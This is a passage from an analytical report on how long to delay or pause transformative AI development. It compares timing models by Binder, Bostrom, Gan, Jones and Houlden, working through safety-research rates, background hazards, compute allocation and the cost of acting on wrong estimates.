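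### Which values of r are reasonable?

All the available values for r are judgments or illustrations, and they apply to different situations.

| Situation | Yearly r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A delay of decades | 2–10% | McAleese's guess and Binder's illustration |
| One extra year, when AI can already automate software engineering | 60–200% | Readings of the AI Futures Project's example |
| The same year, including less productive research | 10–207% | Gan's tests of his own assumption |
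| Later years, after the easier problems are solved | Probably much lower | Bostrom's expectation |

For a delay of a decade or more, any working value from 2% to about 15% is defensible, including the base case's 10%. The top of that range allows for a burst of progress followed by a long slowdown, as in the earlier example. For a delay of about a year near the end of AI development, both 10% and 100% are possible, though the source of the 100% figure offered it only as an example.

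Even a fairly rough measurement of the productivity of safety research would be useful. Gan considers a regulator who wants to promise both a monthly limit on risk and a maximum delay of 12 months. In his scenario, the regulator can't keep both promises under any policy if productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, but can keep them with a policy Gan constructs if productivity is at least 69%. The regulator would therefore need evidence that research removes at least about half of the hazard in a year at the usual level of spending. No test result or forecast yet comes close to showing this.

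## Does safety improve with years or with effort?

People lower the risk by doing research, although a rate such as 10% a year makes the decline look automatic. For that research they need computing power and access to AI systems similar to the one they want to make safe. Some of the work also has to happen in sequence, since nobody can fix a problem before finding it. The rate of risk reduction r therefore depends on what people do during a delay as well as on how long it lasts.

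### From effort to a yearly rate

Let E be all the safety work that anyone has done so far, and suppose that the transition risk falls as a power of this total:

p = p0 · (E/E0)^(−a)

where E0 is the total today. If a is 0.5, the risk halves each time the total quadruples. Differentiating the logarithm of p gives

r = a · (growth rate of E) = a · e/E

where e is the work people do per year. The rate r depends on this year's work as a share of all the work so far.

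The numbers here are illustrative, because estimating a would require measurements of r. If a is 0.5 and E grows by 20% a year, r is 10%, as in the base case. If yearly effort is constant instead, and E0 equals ten years of that effort, r starts at 5%. After ten years, E has doubled and r has fallen to 2.5%.

| Years from now | Total effort, growing 20% a year | Transition risk | Total effort, constant yearly work | Transition risk |
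|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 7.4 | 3.7% | 2 | 7.1% |
| 23 | about 100 | 1.0% | 3.3 | 5.5% |
| 40 | about 3,000 | 0.18% | 5 | 4.5% |

On these assumptions, the base case's 23-year delay lowers the risk to 1% only if total effort grows to about 100 times what it is today. With constant yearly effort, reaching 1% would take about 1,000 years. Binder's condition would still give a delay of about 20 years, but the transition would then carry a 5.7% risk.

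A field whose annual effort has grown by 20% a year for a long time has accumulated about five years' worth of work at its current level. If annual effort stops growing, r falls gradually from 10% to 5% over the next five years. If a funding cut halves annual effort, r halves immediately.

### How much effort goes into safety?

To use this formula, we need to know how fast E is growing. Each figure below covers one input, and none gives a growth rate for the whole field.

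*How much technical talent is there?* (2026) describes access to technical talent as the bottleneck for safety work. MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers, has supported several hundred scholars since 2021. That number leaves out people who entered the field by other routes and includes any who have left, so it doesn't measure the field's size.

Funding is harder to interpret because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists money for "resilience", which includes protecting society from AI's effects as well as technical work. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions to AI resilience, and Britain's AI Security Institute awarded up to £4 million in seed grants for safeguarding societal systems. Even 1% of the OpenAI Foundation's pledge would be $250 million, so total funding for research on the transition itself depends heavily on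 how the foundation divides the money. For comparison, private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects figures on computing power. Anthropic reported that safety took about 6% of its research computing power in one week of 2026, which means a smaller share of its total computing power. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning superintelligence. Because the pledge was a share of a fixed amount, it would equal just over 1% of the company's total by 2027 if that total doubled every year. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

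The choice of how to measure effort can affect r more than the accuracy of the figures does. Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. If computing power for safety grew that fast and was the right measure of effort, E would grow at a continuous rate of 139% a year and, with a at 0.5, r would be 69%. If trained people are the bottleneck and their total work grows by 20% a year, r is only 10% for the same a.

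AI systems now do some of the research too, which adds to E but doesn't show up in a headcount. Gan, for example, used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check algebra and to write simulation code, then checked all its output.

Not all safety work bears on the transition, either. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts safety papers by topic and finds that from 2020 to 2025 the share on understanding models fell from 56% to 33%, and the share on agent foundations, the most theoretical topic, fell from 18% to under 1%. The share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The 2020 percentages would fit a sample of only 34 papers, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Much of the newer work responds to released chat models, and some of it may do little to make superintelligence safer. Counting every safety paper could therefore overstate the growth of E.

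### When the work happens

Adding research hours into a single total also gives an hour long before the transition the same weight as an hour just before it. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the value of the same work could vary more than tenfold depending on when it is done.

Early research suffers from what Toby Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may later discover that the main danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that waiting for better tools would have made the work much easier. Research on specific problems therefore tends to be worth more when the danger is close.

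Recruitment, training and changes of direction are worth more the earlier they happen. Ord thought an hour spent building the movement early on could produce a hundred hours of later work. The movement can grow by more than 10% a year, but its growth slows once the most interested people have joined. Under the effort formula, r would then fall as well.

When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, so he recommended concentrating on growth for a decade and leaving most research on specific problems until later. The AI Futures Project's members expect AI to automate software engineering by 2030. If they are right, recruits have little time to become useful, and by Ord's reasoning more of the effort should now go to specific problems.

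His remaining consideration, serial depth, is a reason to think that extra people can't fully replace extra time. Builders can't start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. He refers to *The Mythical Man-Month*, Fred Brooks's book on software projects, which argues that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. If a fraction f of a research programme has to happen in sequence, and n times as many people share the rest equally, the programme runs faster by a factor of

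1 / [f + (1 − f)/n]

If a fraction f of the work must be done in sequence, adding staff can speed up a programme by a factor of at most 1/f. Suppose a programme takes four years and half of it is sequential, because researchers must train a model and study its behaviour before they can design the next experiment. Doubling the staff shortens the programme to three years, but no number of people can finish it in less than two.

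Serial depth is a strong argument for delay, but only up to a point. Ord was least certain about this factor, because the business examples he knew of involved a couple of years at most. If safety research is similar, serial depth could justify a delay of a few years, but hardly one of several decades.

### Gan's learning function

Gan models both time and effort. In his models, safety knowledge grows each month by a normal amount multiplied by y(s), where s is the share of a lab's computing power that goes to safety:

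y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s / 5%)

When safety gets its usual 5% share of computing power, y is 1. Half of normal learning needs no dedicated computing power. For example, a lab can learn by studying models it has already released. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so quadrupling the share doubles it.

| Safety's share of computing power | Speed of learning compared with normal | r if the normal rate is 10% |
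|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 5% |
| 5% | 1.00 | 10% |
| 10% | 1.21 | 12% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 15% |
| 55% | 2.16 | 22% |
| 100% | 2.74 | 27% |

Even a lab that puts all its computing power into safety can't fit three normal years of learning into one. The shape of the function and both values of 0.5 are assumptions.

The function uses the share of computing power that goes to safety, not the amount. A lab that keeps that share at 5% learns no faster after its computing power has quadrupled, perhaps because larger models take more computing power to study. With a fixed share, r is constant over time, as in Binder's model. If the function used the amount instead, the same lab would be learning 1.5 times as fast after a year.

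In his work on allocating computing power, Gan compares extra safety effort alone with extra effort plus extra time. A lab that diverts computing power from its customers to safety adds only effort, because stronger models still arrive on their original dates. Diverting it from capability research also slows development, which gives safety work more time.

In the scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe, a lab can lower the risk to 58% without any delay by raising safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 14.8%, all taken from customers' share. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing power in safety and reduces that share later, it can lower the risk to 51% while taking the same amount from customers, because safety knowledge gained early protects more of the later models.

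Adding a little more safety research to the 14.8% removes 25% more hazard when the computing power comes from capability research than when it comes from customers, because the slowdown gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives. But if safety research were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, taking the computing power from customers would remove more hazard, because slowing capability research would leave the lab exposed to each dangerous model for longer.

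Time also matters more when research needs little computing power. If nine-tenths of normal learning needed no computing power, doubling safety's share of that power would speed up learning by only 4%, but a slowdown would still give all of the learning more time. Gan finds that slowing capability research is then the cheaper way to improve safety, however much computing power customers could use afterwards.

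### Bostrom's phases

Gan's main scenario assumes that researchers learn the same amount from a month of research, whichever model they have. In Bostrom's model of uneven progress, access to the system that people intend to launch matters most. The table expands the earlier outline to include what researchers can do in each phase.

| Phase | Length | What researchers can do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
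| 1 | Until the system exists | Study weaker systems and develop theory | Moderate |
| 2a | Weeks to months | Test the real system under restrictions, raise its capabilities slowly and build in oversight | Very fast |
| 2b | About a year | Continue with help from advanced AI, after solving the easiest problems | Fast |
| 2c | Several years | Work on harder problems | About as in phase 1 |
| 2d | Indefinite | Do fundamental research or design new kinds of system | Very slow |

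If progress in phase k has a continuous rate r_k, and Δt_k is the time spent in that phase before launch, the risk at launch is

p = p0 · exp(−Σ r_k Δt_k)

In the earlier example, the risk halves in the first three months with the real system and then falls more slowly. We assume here that a 12-month pause before the system exists lowers the risk by 5%. The first 12 months with the system lower it by 62%, and the next 12 by only 12%.

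If developers pause before the system exists, researchers can still make the rapid safety gains later. But Bostrom warns that if people conclude an early pause was pointless, they may refuse a later one that would achieve more. A leading developer's head start of a few months is too short for most research programmes, but it could cover much of phase 2a.

In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability sooner than expected and then pause before launch. This result depends on his goal, which counts ordinary deaths and gives less weight to later years. If only humanity's survival matters, skipping a year of phase 1 avoids a background hazard of about 0.1% but gives up a 5% relative reduction in the risk at launch. With these numbers, skipping the year lowers the total risk only if the launch risk is already below about 2%.

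In Gan's main scenario, by contrast, a 12-month pause that moves computing power from capability research to safety works best at the very start, when it lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. This result differs from Bostrom's partly because every new AI system developed along the way is dangerous in Gan's model, while in Bostrom's, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so safety knowledge prevents no harm before then.

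Gan also tests the idea that stronger models make safety research more productive. Even when productivity triples as AI advances, pausing at the start remains best. Delaying the pause helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also loses its value as models change, which is a form of Ord's nearsightedness. The best time to start the pause is then month 9.2, and the pause lowers the risk to 27% instead of 30%.

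### What a year of pausing achieves

How much a lab learns during a pause depends on what it uses its computing power for. The next table applies Gan's function and fitted rate to a 12-month pause at the start of the same scenario, after which development follows its full-speed path.

| Use of computing power during the pause | Equivalent months of normal learning | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
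| All of it serves customers | 6 | 57% |
| Safety keeps its usual 5% | 12 | 40% |
| Capability research's share moves to safety | 26 | 15% |
| All of it goes to safety | 33 | 9% |

The AI Futures Project lists four options for slowing a leading lab, and one is a pause in which customers get all the computing power. This pause would halve the speed of learning but still lower the risk.

Falling funding would have a similar effect. Suppose the total effort so far equals five years of work at current funding, and a is 0.5. Another year at current funding lowers the risk by 8.7%, a year at half the funding lowers it by 4.7%, and a year at triple the funding lowers it by 21%. Bostrom worries that a campaign for a pause could lead AI companies to play down the danger and give safety researchers fewer resources. He thinks it could also increase safety funding, if governments and companies see that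 as an acceptable alternative to pausing.

A pause can achieve more than a normal year if researchers and computing power move to safety. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about half of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2025 and about 60% of Anthropic's. In Gan's scenario, moving capability research's share to safety would give safety research eleven times its usual computing power, but it would need enough skilled people to use it well. Capability researchers already know the systems, though some would need time to learn safety work. If a shortage of people cut the returns to computing power, so that the exponent in Gan's function were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the pause would be worth 16 months of normal learning instead of 26.

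A long pause also slows learning, because researchers get no new systems to study. Gan's function leaves out this slowdown, so the lab keeps learning from a frozen model at the same rate for as long as the pause lasts. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a pause from 2035 to 2040, which Gan describes as starting once AI has reached the level of top human experts. Five years at his fitted rate, with safety at its usual share, would remove 99.4% of the later hazard, although he fitted that rate to an earlier stage of development. With the illustrative rates used for Bostrom's phases, five years would lower the risk by 71%, mostly in the first year.

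## How many years does each input add or remove?

In Binder's model, the decision-maker waits until preparation has cut the risk from today's level, p0, to the threshold p*. If the risk falls at a constant rate r, it halves every ln(2)/r years. The delay is the number of halvings between p0 and p* times the years each one takes. In the base case (p0 = 10%, r = 10%, δ = 0.1%), the threshold is 0.99%, which is 3.3 halvings below 10%. Each halving takes 6.9 years, so the delay is 23.1 years.

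Changing p0 moves the starting point. Changing δ or r moves the threshold, but r also changes the time per halving, so its effect is harder to predict. The next three tables each change one input and keep the other two at their base-case values.

### The background hazard

| Yearly background hazard δ | Where the figure comes from | Threshold risk | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 870,000 | Maximum natural risk, from the survival of the genus *Homo* | 0.001% | 90.7 |
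| 1 in 87,000 | Maximum natural risk, from the survival of *Homo sapiens* | 0.011% | 67.7 |
| 1 in 14,000 | The same, on the most cautious assumption | 0.071% | 49.4 |
| 0.01% | Low end of the range for non-AI risk | 0.10% | 46.1 |
| 0.03% | Middle of that range | 0.30% | 35.1 |
| 0.1% | Base case | 0.99% | 23.1 |
| 0.31% | Base case plus a scaled-down hazard from AI already in use | 3.0% | 12.0 |
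| 1% | Binder's figure for a government that fears destruction in war | 9.1% | 0.95 (about 11 months) |
| 1.11% or more | | 10% or more | 0 |

For a hazard of 1 in 14,000, the working is

t* = (1/0.1) · ln[0.1 × (0.1 + 1/14,000) / (1/14,000)] = 10 × ln(140.1) = 49.4 years

The hazard in the first row is 870 times lower than in the base case, but the delay is only about four times as long. Large disagreements about δ therefore lead to only moderate disagreements about timing. As non-AI risk rises across its whole range, from 0.01% to 0.1%, the delay falls from 46 years to 23.

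The three rows for natural risk would apply only if every human-made danger disappeared. They use maximum rates, so a lower natural risk would make the delay even longer. If the hazard is above 1.11%, the threshold is higher than today's risk of 10%, and waiting is no longer worthwhile.

### Today's transition risk

| Risk of crossing today (p0) | Delay in years |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 (about five weeks) |
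| 5% | 16.2 |
| 10% | 23.1 |
| 25% | 32.3 |
| 50% | 39.2 |
| 75% | 43.3 |
| 100% | 46.2 |

The threshold is 0.99% in every row. For a 50% risk, the delay is 10 × ln(0.5 × 0.101/0.001) = 10 × ln(50.5), or 39.2 years.

Each doubling of the starting risk adds 6.9 years to the delay, because the risk takes that long to halve. Disagreements among pessimists therefore affect the delay less than disagreements among optimists. Someone who thinks the risk is 90% should wait only six years longer than someone who thinks it is 50%, but the difference between 5% and 1% is 16 years. Even if making the transition today meant certain extinction, the delay would be only twice as long as in the base case, because the risk would still be falling by 10% a year.

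### The speed of safety progress

| Yearly rate r | Threshold risk | Delay in years | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% or less | 10% or more | 0 | 90.0% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 9.5 | 90.0% |
| 2% | 4.8% | 37.1 | 91.8% |
| 3% | 3.2% | 37.7 | 93.2% |
| 5% | 2.0% | 32.6 | 94.9% |
| 10% | 0.99% | 23.1 | 96.7% |
| 15% | 0.66% | 18.1 | 97.6% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 7.8 | 99.0% |
| 103% | 0.10% | 4.5 | 99.5% |

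At 3% a year, the delay is (1/0.03) × ln(0.1 × 0.031/0.001) = 33.3 × ln(3.1), or 37.7 years.

As in Bostrom's model, very slow and very fast progress both shorten the wait, so rates of 1% and 50% each give a delay of less than ten years. The last column shows that waiting removes almost none of the original danger at 1% and nearly all of it at 50%.

Using an annual rate instead of a continuous one makes little difference here. If the risk falls by exactly 10% each year, the delay is 22.4 years, about eight months shorter than with a continuous rate of 10%.

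### Deriving the sensitivities

These patterns follow from the formula for the delay:

t* = (1/r) · [ln p0 + ln(δ + r) − ln δ]

Since p0 and δ vary over factors of ten or more, it is more useful to ask how a proportional change in each input affects the delay. This means differentiating with respect to the logarithm of the input:

∂t*/∂ln p0 = 1/r

∂t*/∂ln δ = −1/(δ + r)

∂t*/∂ln r = 1/(δ + r) − t*

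In the base case, these equal 10, −9.9 and −13.2 years. A 1% proportional rise in p0 (from 10% to 10.1%) therefore adds 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The same proportional rise removes about five weeks for δ and about seven for r. The full formula is better for larger changes.

| Input | Delay if the input is halved, in years | Delay if the input is doubled, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Background hazard δ | 30.0 | 16.3 |
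| Starting risk p0 | 16.2 | 30.1 |
| Rate of safety progress r | 32.6 | 15.0 |

When δ is much smaller than r, the sensitivity to δ is close to −1/r, so a tenfold rise in δ shortens the delay by about ln(10)/r, or 2.3/r, years. Doubling p0 lengthens it by ln(2)/r, or 0.69/r, years. Both effects are larger when safety progress is slow. For example, raising δ from 0.01% to 0.1% shortens the delay by 76 years if r is 3%, 23 years if r is 10% and less than five years if r is 50%.

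The sensitivity to r has two terms because faster progress has two effects. It makes further waiting more productive, which lowers the threshold and adds 1/(δ + r). It also shortens every halving, which subtracts t*. The delay is longest when these terms cancel, at t* = 1/(δ + r). With the base case's p0 and δ, the maximum is 38.2 years at r = 2.5%, so faster progress lengthens the delay below that rate and shortens it above.

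Earlier evidence supported working values of r between 2% and 15% for a delay of decades. Across nearly all of that range, faster progress means crossing sooner. A lower hazard strengthens this conclusion because it lowers the r at which the delay is longest. If p0 stays at 10%, that r is always about 25 times δ, or only 0.25% a year for a hazard of 0.01%.

The next table varies δ and r together, with p0 at 10%.

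| Yearly rate r | Delay if δ is 0.01%, in years | Delay if δ is 0.03%, in years | Delay if δ is 0.1%, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 96 | 37 |
| 5% | 78 | 56 | 33 |
| 10% | 46 | 35 | 23 |
| 15% | 33 | 26 | 18 |

The longest delay is about eight times the shortest, although no single input changes the delay that much from the base case. Cutting r from 15% to 2% only doubles the delay in the last column but more than quadruples it in the first. How much it matters to measure safety progress therefore depends on how safe the world is during the delay.

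### Models in which AI makes people richer

Economists have asked a related question in which the benefit of AI is economic growth rather than protection from other dangers. In the simplest model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, an AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of killing everyone while people use it. People choose how long to use it before switching it off for good. Waiting doesn't make the AI safer in this model, so the model gives how long to use it rather than how long to delay it.

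The rule is to keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption per person at $40,000, a ratio of about six. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people should stop when the ratio reaches ten.

The time this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If utility rises with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling is worth the same, consumption has to grow 55-fold, and people should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses value faster, as in the standard utility function with a risk aversion of 2, consumption only has to grow by 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead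 of 1%, the target ratio is five, which is already below six, so people should never switch the AI on. Jones describes the 1% and 2% as "completely made up".

Like Binder's model, his second model has a one-off risk, but the only choice is between adopting AI permanently and never adopting it. With 10% growth and a risk aversion of 2, adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below 4.9%. If the AI also halves the death rate, that cut-off rises to 29%. Longer lives make this much difference because their value doesn't shrink as people get richer. Counting ordinary deaths in the timing models similarly raises the base case's threshold from 1% to 19%.

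But a risk cut-off for a now-or-never choice is too high for someone who can wait. A planner who would accept a 29% risk rather than give up AI for ever might still prefer to spend ten years reducing that risk first. Jones likewise suggests in his conclusion that people could delay until they can't lower the risk any further, and only then use calculations like his.

Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the missing option to delay. During a pause, the yearly risk of running the AI falls at a continuous rate of 10%, the same r as in the base case, and the economy grows by 2% a year without AI. This growth makes people less eager to use the AI at all, and in a close variant of the 40-year case it cuts the time they should run the AI from 37 years to 15.

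The post's table of best pauses is weak evidence for any particular number of years, because the code behind it found local optima instead of global ones. Binder warned about this error, where the first step of waiting doesn't look worthwhile although a longer wait would be. The table includes a five-year pause, which lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.6%, and a 13-year pause, which lowers it to 0.27%. The longer pause goes with a lower discount rate. For many other inputs, the table gives no pause. Houlden added a correction in August 2025, and the corrected code produced pauses for more of the inputs.

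The optimal pause in growth models is short mainly because of the discount rate. Houlden notes that this rate can also stand for the yearly existential risk from sources other than AI, which is δ in Binder's model. Governments in the United States and Britain use discount rates of roughly 2% to 4%. With the other inputs at their base-case values, the optimal delay is zero for any hazard above 1.11% a year.

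Forty years at a yearly risk of 1% add up to a 33% chance of extinction. As a rough conversion, setting p0 to 33% and r to 10% in Binder's formula gives a delay of 35 years with a hazard of 0.1%, but only seven years if a discount rate of 2% replaces the hazard. This conversion overstates the urgency, because people in the growth models also value the years before they use AI, while Binder's decision-maker doesn't.

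Growiec and Prettner find that if nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer never to develop transformative AI. The prospect of enormous wealth outweighs the risk only if the value of extra consumption can grow without limit.

Spending on safety can also shorten the delay. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if he gives no weight to future generations. In a timing model, effective spending raises r. If it doubled r in the base case, the delay would fall by eight years and the chance of a good outcome would rise from 96.7% to 98.0%.

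### The published inputs side by side

| Source | Goal | Yearly cost of waiting | Starting risk | Yearly r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | Highest chance of a safe crossing | 0.1% background hazard | None given | 10% | Cross once the risk is below 1% |
| Bostrom, one example | Most years of life for people now alive | 2.5%, from ordinary deaths | 50% | 5.1% | Wait 8.8 years |
| Gan | Keep a monthly risk limit and a 12-month deadline | 2.8% at first, from AI already in use | 75% | 103%, applied to the hazard | No best date |
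| Jones | Highest discounted welfare | No option to wait | 1% or 2% per year of use | None | Use AI for 2.4 to 40 years, or never |
| Houlden | Highest discounted welfare | Discount rate | 1% per year of use | 10% | Pause for 5 or 13 years in some cases, before the correction |

Any two of these sources disagree about more than one thing, so their results can't be compared directly. Even "risk" refers to different quantities in different sources. In the growth models, a 1% risk recurs every year, so it can be more dangerous than a one-off risk of 10%.

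### Gan's inputs with Binder's goal

Gan's problem also reduces to counting halvings. Before any safety research, the hazard from his most advanced model is about 57 times the monthly limit, so it must be halved 5.8 times to meet the limit. A lab that puts all its computing power into safety halves the hazard every 2.9 months, so it needs at least 17.2 months.

The difference comes from how Gan chooses the target. Binder's threshold depends on the background hazard, whereas Gan sets the limit so that a lab complying with it falls exactly 12 months behind its full-speed schedule. When Gan reruns the scenario with a starting risk of 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%, he lowers the limit in proportion, so the number of halvings and the productivity that safety research must reach stay the same. In Binder's model, a lower starting risk always shortens a positive delay.

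To find the best delay for Binder's goal with Gan's inputs, let H be the cumulative hazard of the transition today. For a 75% risk, H is 1.386. If research lowers the hazard at rate r, the chance of a good outcome after waiting t years is

W(t) = exp(−δt − H · exp(−rt))

which is highest at

t* = (1/r) · ln(rH/δ)

With r at 103% and a background hazard of 0.1%, the delay is 7.0 years. Reading the same scenario as a yearly fall in probability lowers r to 63% and lengthens the delay to 9.8 years. Both delays are much longer than the 12 months his deadline allows, because Binder's decision-maker has no rival. They also depend on research keeping up its first-year pace for seven years or more, which no source supports.

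The hazard from AI already in use can shorten this delay considerably. In Gan's scenario, a paused lab's current model starts with a hazard of about 2.8% a year, but safety research reduces that hazard as fast as it reduces the hazard from later models. Including the current model's hazard therefore leaves the best delay at 7.0 years. If that hazard stayed at 2.8%, the best delay would be 3.8 years. The best delay thus depends on whether researchers can make existing systems safer, as well as future ones.

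### From Binder to Bostrom, one input at a time

With p0 at 10%, Binder's inputs give a delay of 23.1 years, against 8.8 years in Bostrom's example. The gap of about 14 years is the net result of two much larger, opposite effects. The next table gives the delay for every combination of their inputs.

| Starting risk | Yearly r | Delay if only survival counts, in years | Delay if ordinary deaths count, in years |
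|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 23.1 (base case) | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 39.2 | 9.5 |
| 10% | 5.1% | 32.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.1% | 63.6 | 8.8 (Bostrom's example) |

For example, if the risk is 50% and r is 10%, counting ordinary deaths gives a threshold of (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.1), or 19.4%. The delay is then 10 × ln(50/19.4), or 9.5 years.

From the base case, raising the risk to 50% adds 16 years, and slowing progress to 5.1% adds nine. Making both changes adds 40 years, more than the sum of their separate effects, because each extra halving of the risk takes almost twice as long at the slower rate. Changing the goal then removes 55 years. If the goal is changed first, that removes all 23 years of the base case, and the new safety inputs add back 8.8. In either order, the goal accounts for more than the whole difference, and Bostrom's more pessimistic safety inputs offset part of the reduction.

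As long as both delays are positive, the choice of goal changes the best delay by the logarithm of the ratio between the two thresholds, divided by r. This is 55 years when r is 5.1% and 30 years when r is 10%. The base case loses only 23 years because a delay can't be negative. With Gan's much faster progress, the best delay is 7.0 years if only survival counts and 3.9 if ordinary deaths count, a difference of only three years. Disagreement about whose interests count therefore matters less to the best delay if safety research turns out to be fast.

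Assuming a constant death rate also exaggerates the effect. With the rising death rate described earlier, Bostrom's example gives about 17 years, so the goal accounts for about 47 years instead of 55.

Which other inputs are worth measuring also depends on the goal. If only survival counts, halving r from 10% to about 5% adds nine years at a starting risk of 10%, and 24 years at a starting risk of 50%. If ordinary deaths count and the starting risk is 50%, any r between 5% and 15% gives a delay of 8.5 to 9.6 years, so a better estimate within that range would hardly change the date. The starting risk matters much more, because lowering it to 10% eliminates the delay.

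## How much is lost by acting on the wrong numbers?

A change in one input can move the recommended delay by decades, but it usually affects the chance of a good outcome much less. In the base case, that chance is 90.0% with no delay, 96.7% with a delay of 23 years, and still 95.1% with a delay of 50. Any delay between 8 and 53 years comes within two percentage points of the best result. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is named.

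Suppose the base case is true, but a planner gets one input wrong and chooses the delay accordingly.

| What the planner wrongly believes | Delay chosen, in years | Chance of a good outcome | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all inputs correct) | 23.1 | 96.7% | 0 |
| δ is 0.01% | 46.1 | 95.4% | 1.3 |
| δ is 1 in 870,000 (natural risk only) | 90.7 | 91.3% | 5.4 |
| δ is 1% | 0.95 | 90.8% | 5.9 |
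| p0 is 1% | 0.1 | 90.1% | 6.7 |
| p0 is 50% | 39.2 | 96.0% | 0.8 |
| r is 2% | 37.1 | 96.1% | 0.6 |
| r is 15% | 18.1 | 96.6% | 0.1 |
| r is 103% | 4.5 | 93.2% | 3.5 |

A planner who gets δ wrong by a factor of ten loses only 1.3 points if they use the low end of the range for non-AI risk. They lose four times as much if they count only natural risk, because they then wait most of a century while the actual risk is far higher than estimates based on the fossil record.

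Small errors cost little because the benefit of another year's preparation almost equals its cost near the best date. For an error of Δ years, the proportional loss is about

½ · δ(δ + r) · Δ²

In the base case, the loss from a five-year error is about 0.13%, and doubling a small error quadruples the loss. For larger errors, the direction also matters. Crossing 20 years too early loses 4.4 points, compared with 1.1 for crossing 20 years too late, because early preparation removes risk much faster than waiting adds it.

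This is a reason to err on the side of waiting only if δ is known to be low. If the true hazard is 1% a year, a 23-year delay gives a 79% chance of a good outcome, while the best delay, about 11 months, gives 90%.

Other models also have flat optima. In Gan's comparison of start dates for a 12-month safety pause, choosing the best date instead of starting at once gains at most about three percentage points. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), starting the dangerous period immediately instead of in 15 years lowers the return on a year of science by at most about 5%.

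### Averaging over possible hazards

A planner who is unsure about δ might use the middle estimate, but this can give the wrong date. Suppose that hazards of 0.001%, 0.1% and 1% a year are equally likely. The median is 0.1%, which gives the usual 23 years. To find the best single date, we instead average the chance of survival under each hazard:

S(t) = [exp(−0.00001t) + exp(−0.001t) + exp(−0.01t)] / 3

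The chance of a good outcome is S(t) · (1 − p(t)). It peaks when the proportional gain in safety equals the rate at which S falls, which is an average of the three hazards weighted by how likely humanity is to have survived each one:

D(t) = Σ δᵢ · exp(−δᵢt) / Σ exp(−δᵢt)

At the start, all three weights are equal, so D is the arithmetic mean, 0.367%. Treating that as a constant hazard gives a best delay of 10.4 years. But continued survival is evidence that the hazard is low, so D falls to 0.345% by year 11. Including this fall lengthens the best delay to 11.0 years, less than half the 23-year delay at the median. On average, waiting 11.0 years gives a 93.0% chance of a good outcome, while waiting 23 years gives 91.4%.

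Economists use the same formula for uncertain interest rates. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) showed that one should average the discount factors, not the rates. The effective rate then starts at the mean and falls towards the lowest possible rate, but this can take centuries. In the example above, the effective hazard is still 0.20% after 100 years and reaches 0.04% only after 500. For a delay of one or two decades, the highest plausible hazard matters most.

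Averaging was controversial for interest rates because two equally plausible methods gave opposite answers. *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2010) argues that this puzzle disappears when people plan their consumption optimally. The puzzle doesn't arise for δ, because the overall chance of survival is the average of the chances under each possible hazard.

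*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) applied the idea to the risk of never receiving a promised reward. According to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, one distribution of possible hazards makes the average chance of survival exactly 1/(1 + kt), where k is the mean hazard. If k is 0.1% a year, the effective hazard after 23 years is still 0.098%. When all the plausible hazards are this low, a planner can use their arithmetic mean and ignore the decline in the effective hazard over time.

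A planner who is uncertain about p0 should also use its mean, because the chance of a good outcome falls linearly as p0 rises. If 1%, 10% and 50% are equally likely, the mean is 20.3% and the planner should wait 30 years. Using the median, 10%, would give a wait of 23 years.

### When safety research might achieve nothing

Averaging the rate of safety progress is more misleading. Suppose r is equally likely to be 10% or zero. The mean is 5%, and a certain 5% gives a delay of 33 years. But the expected transition risk is

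p(t) = 0.05 · [1 + exp(−0.1t)]

Preparation reduces the second term but not the first. Let x = exp(−0.1t). Further delay stops helping when 0.005x = 0.001 · (0.95 − 0.05x), which gives x = 0.188 and a delay of 16.7 years.

The delay is shorter because, over time, most of the remaining risk comes from the case where research doesn't work. The expected risk falls by 5% a year at first, but by only 1.6% a year by year 17. Waiting 17 years gives a 92.5% chance of a good outcome on average, and waiting 33 years gives 91.8%.

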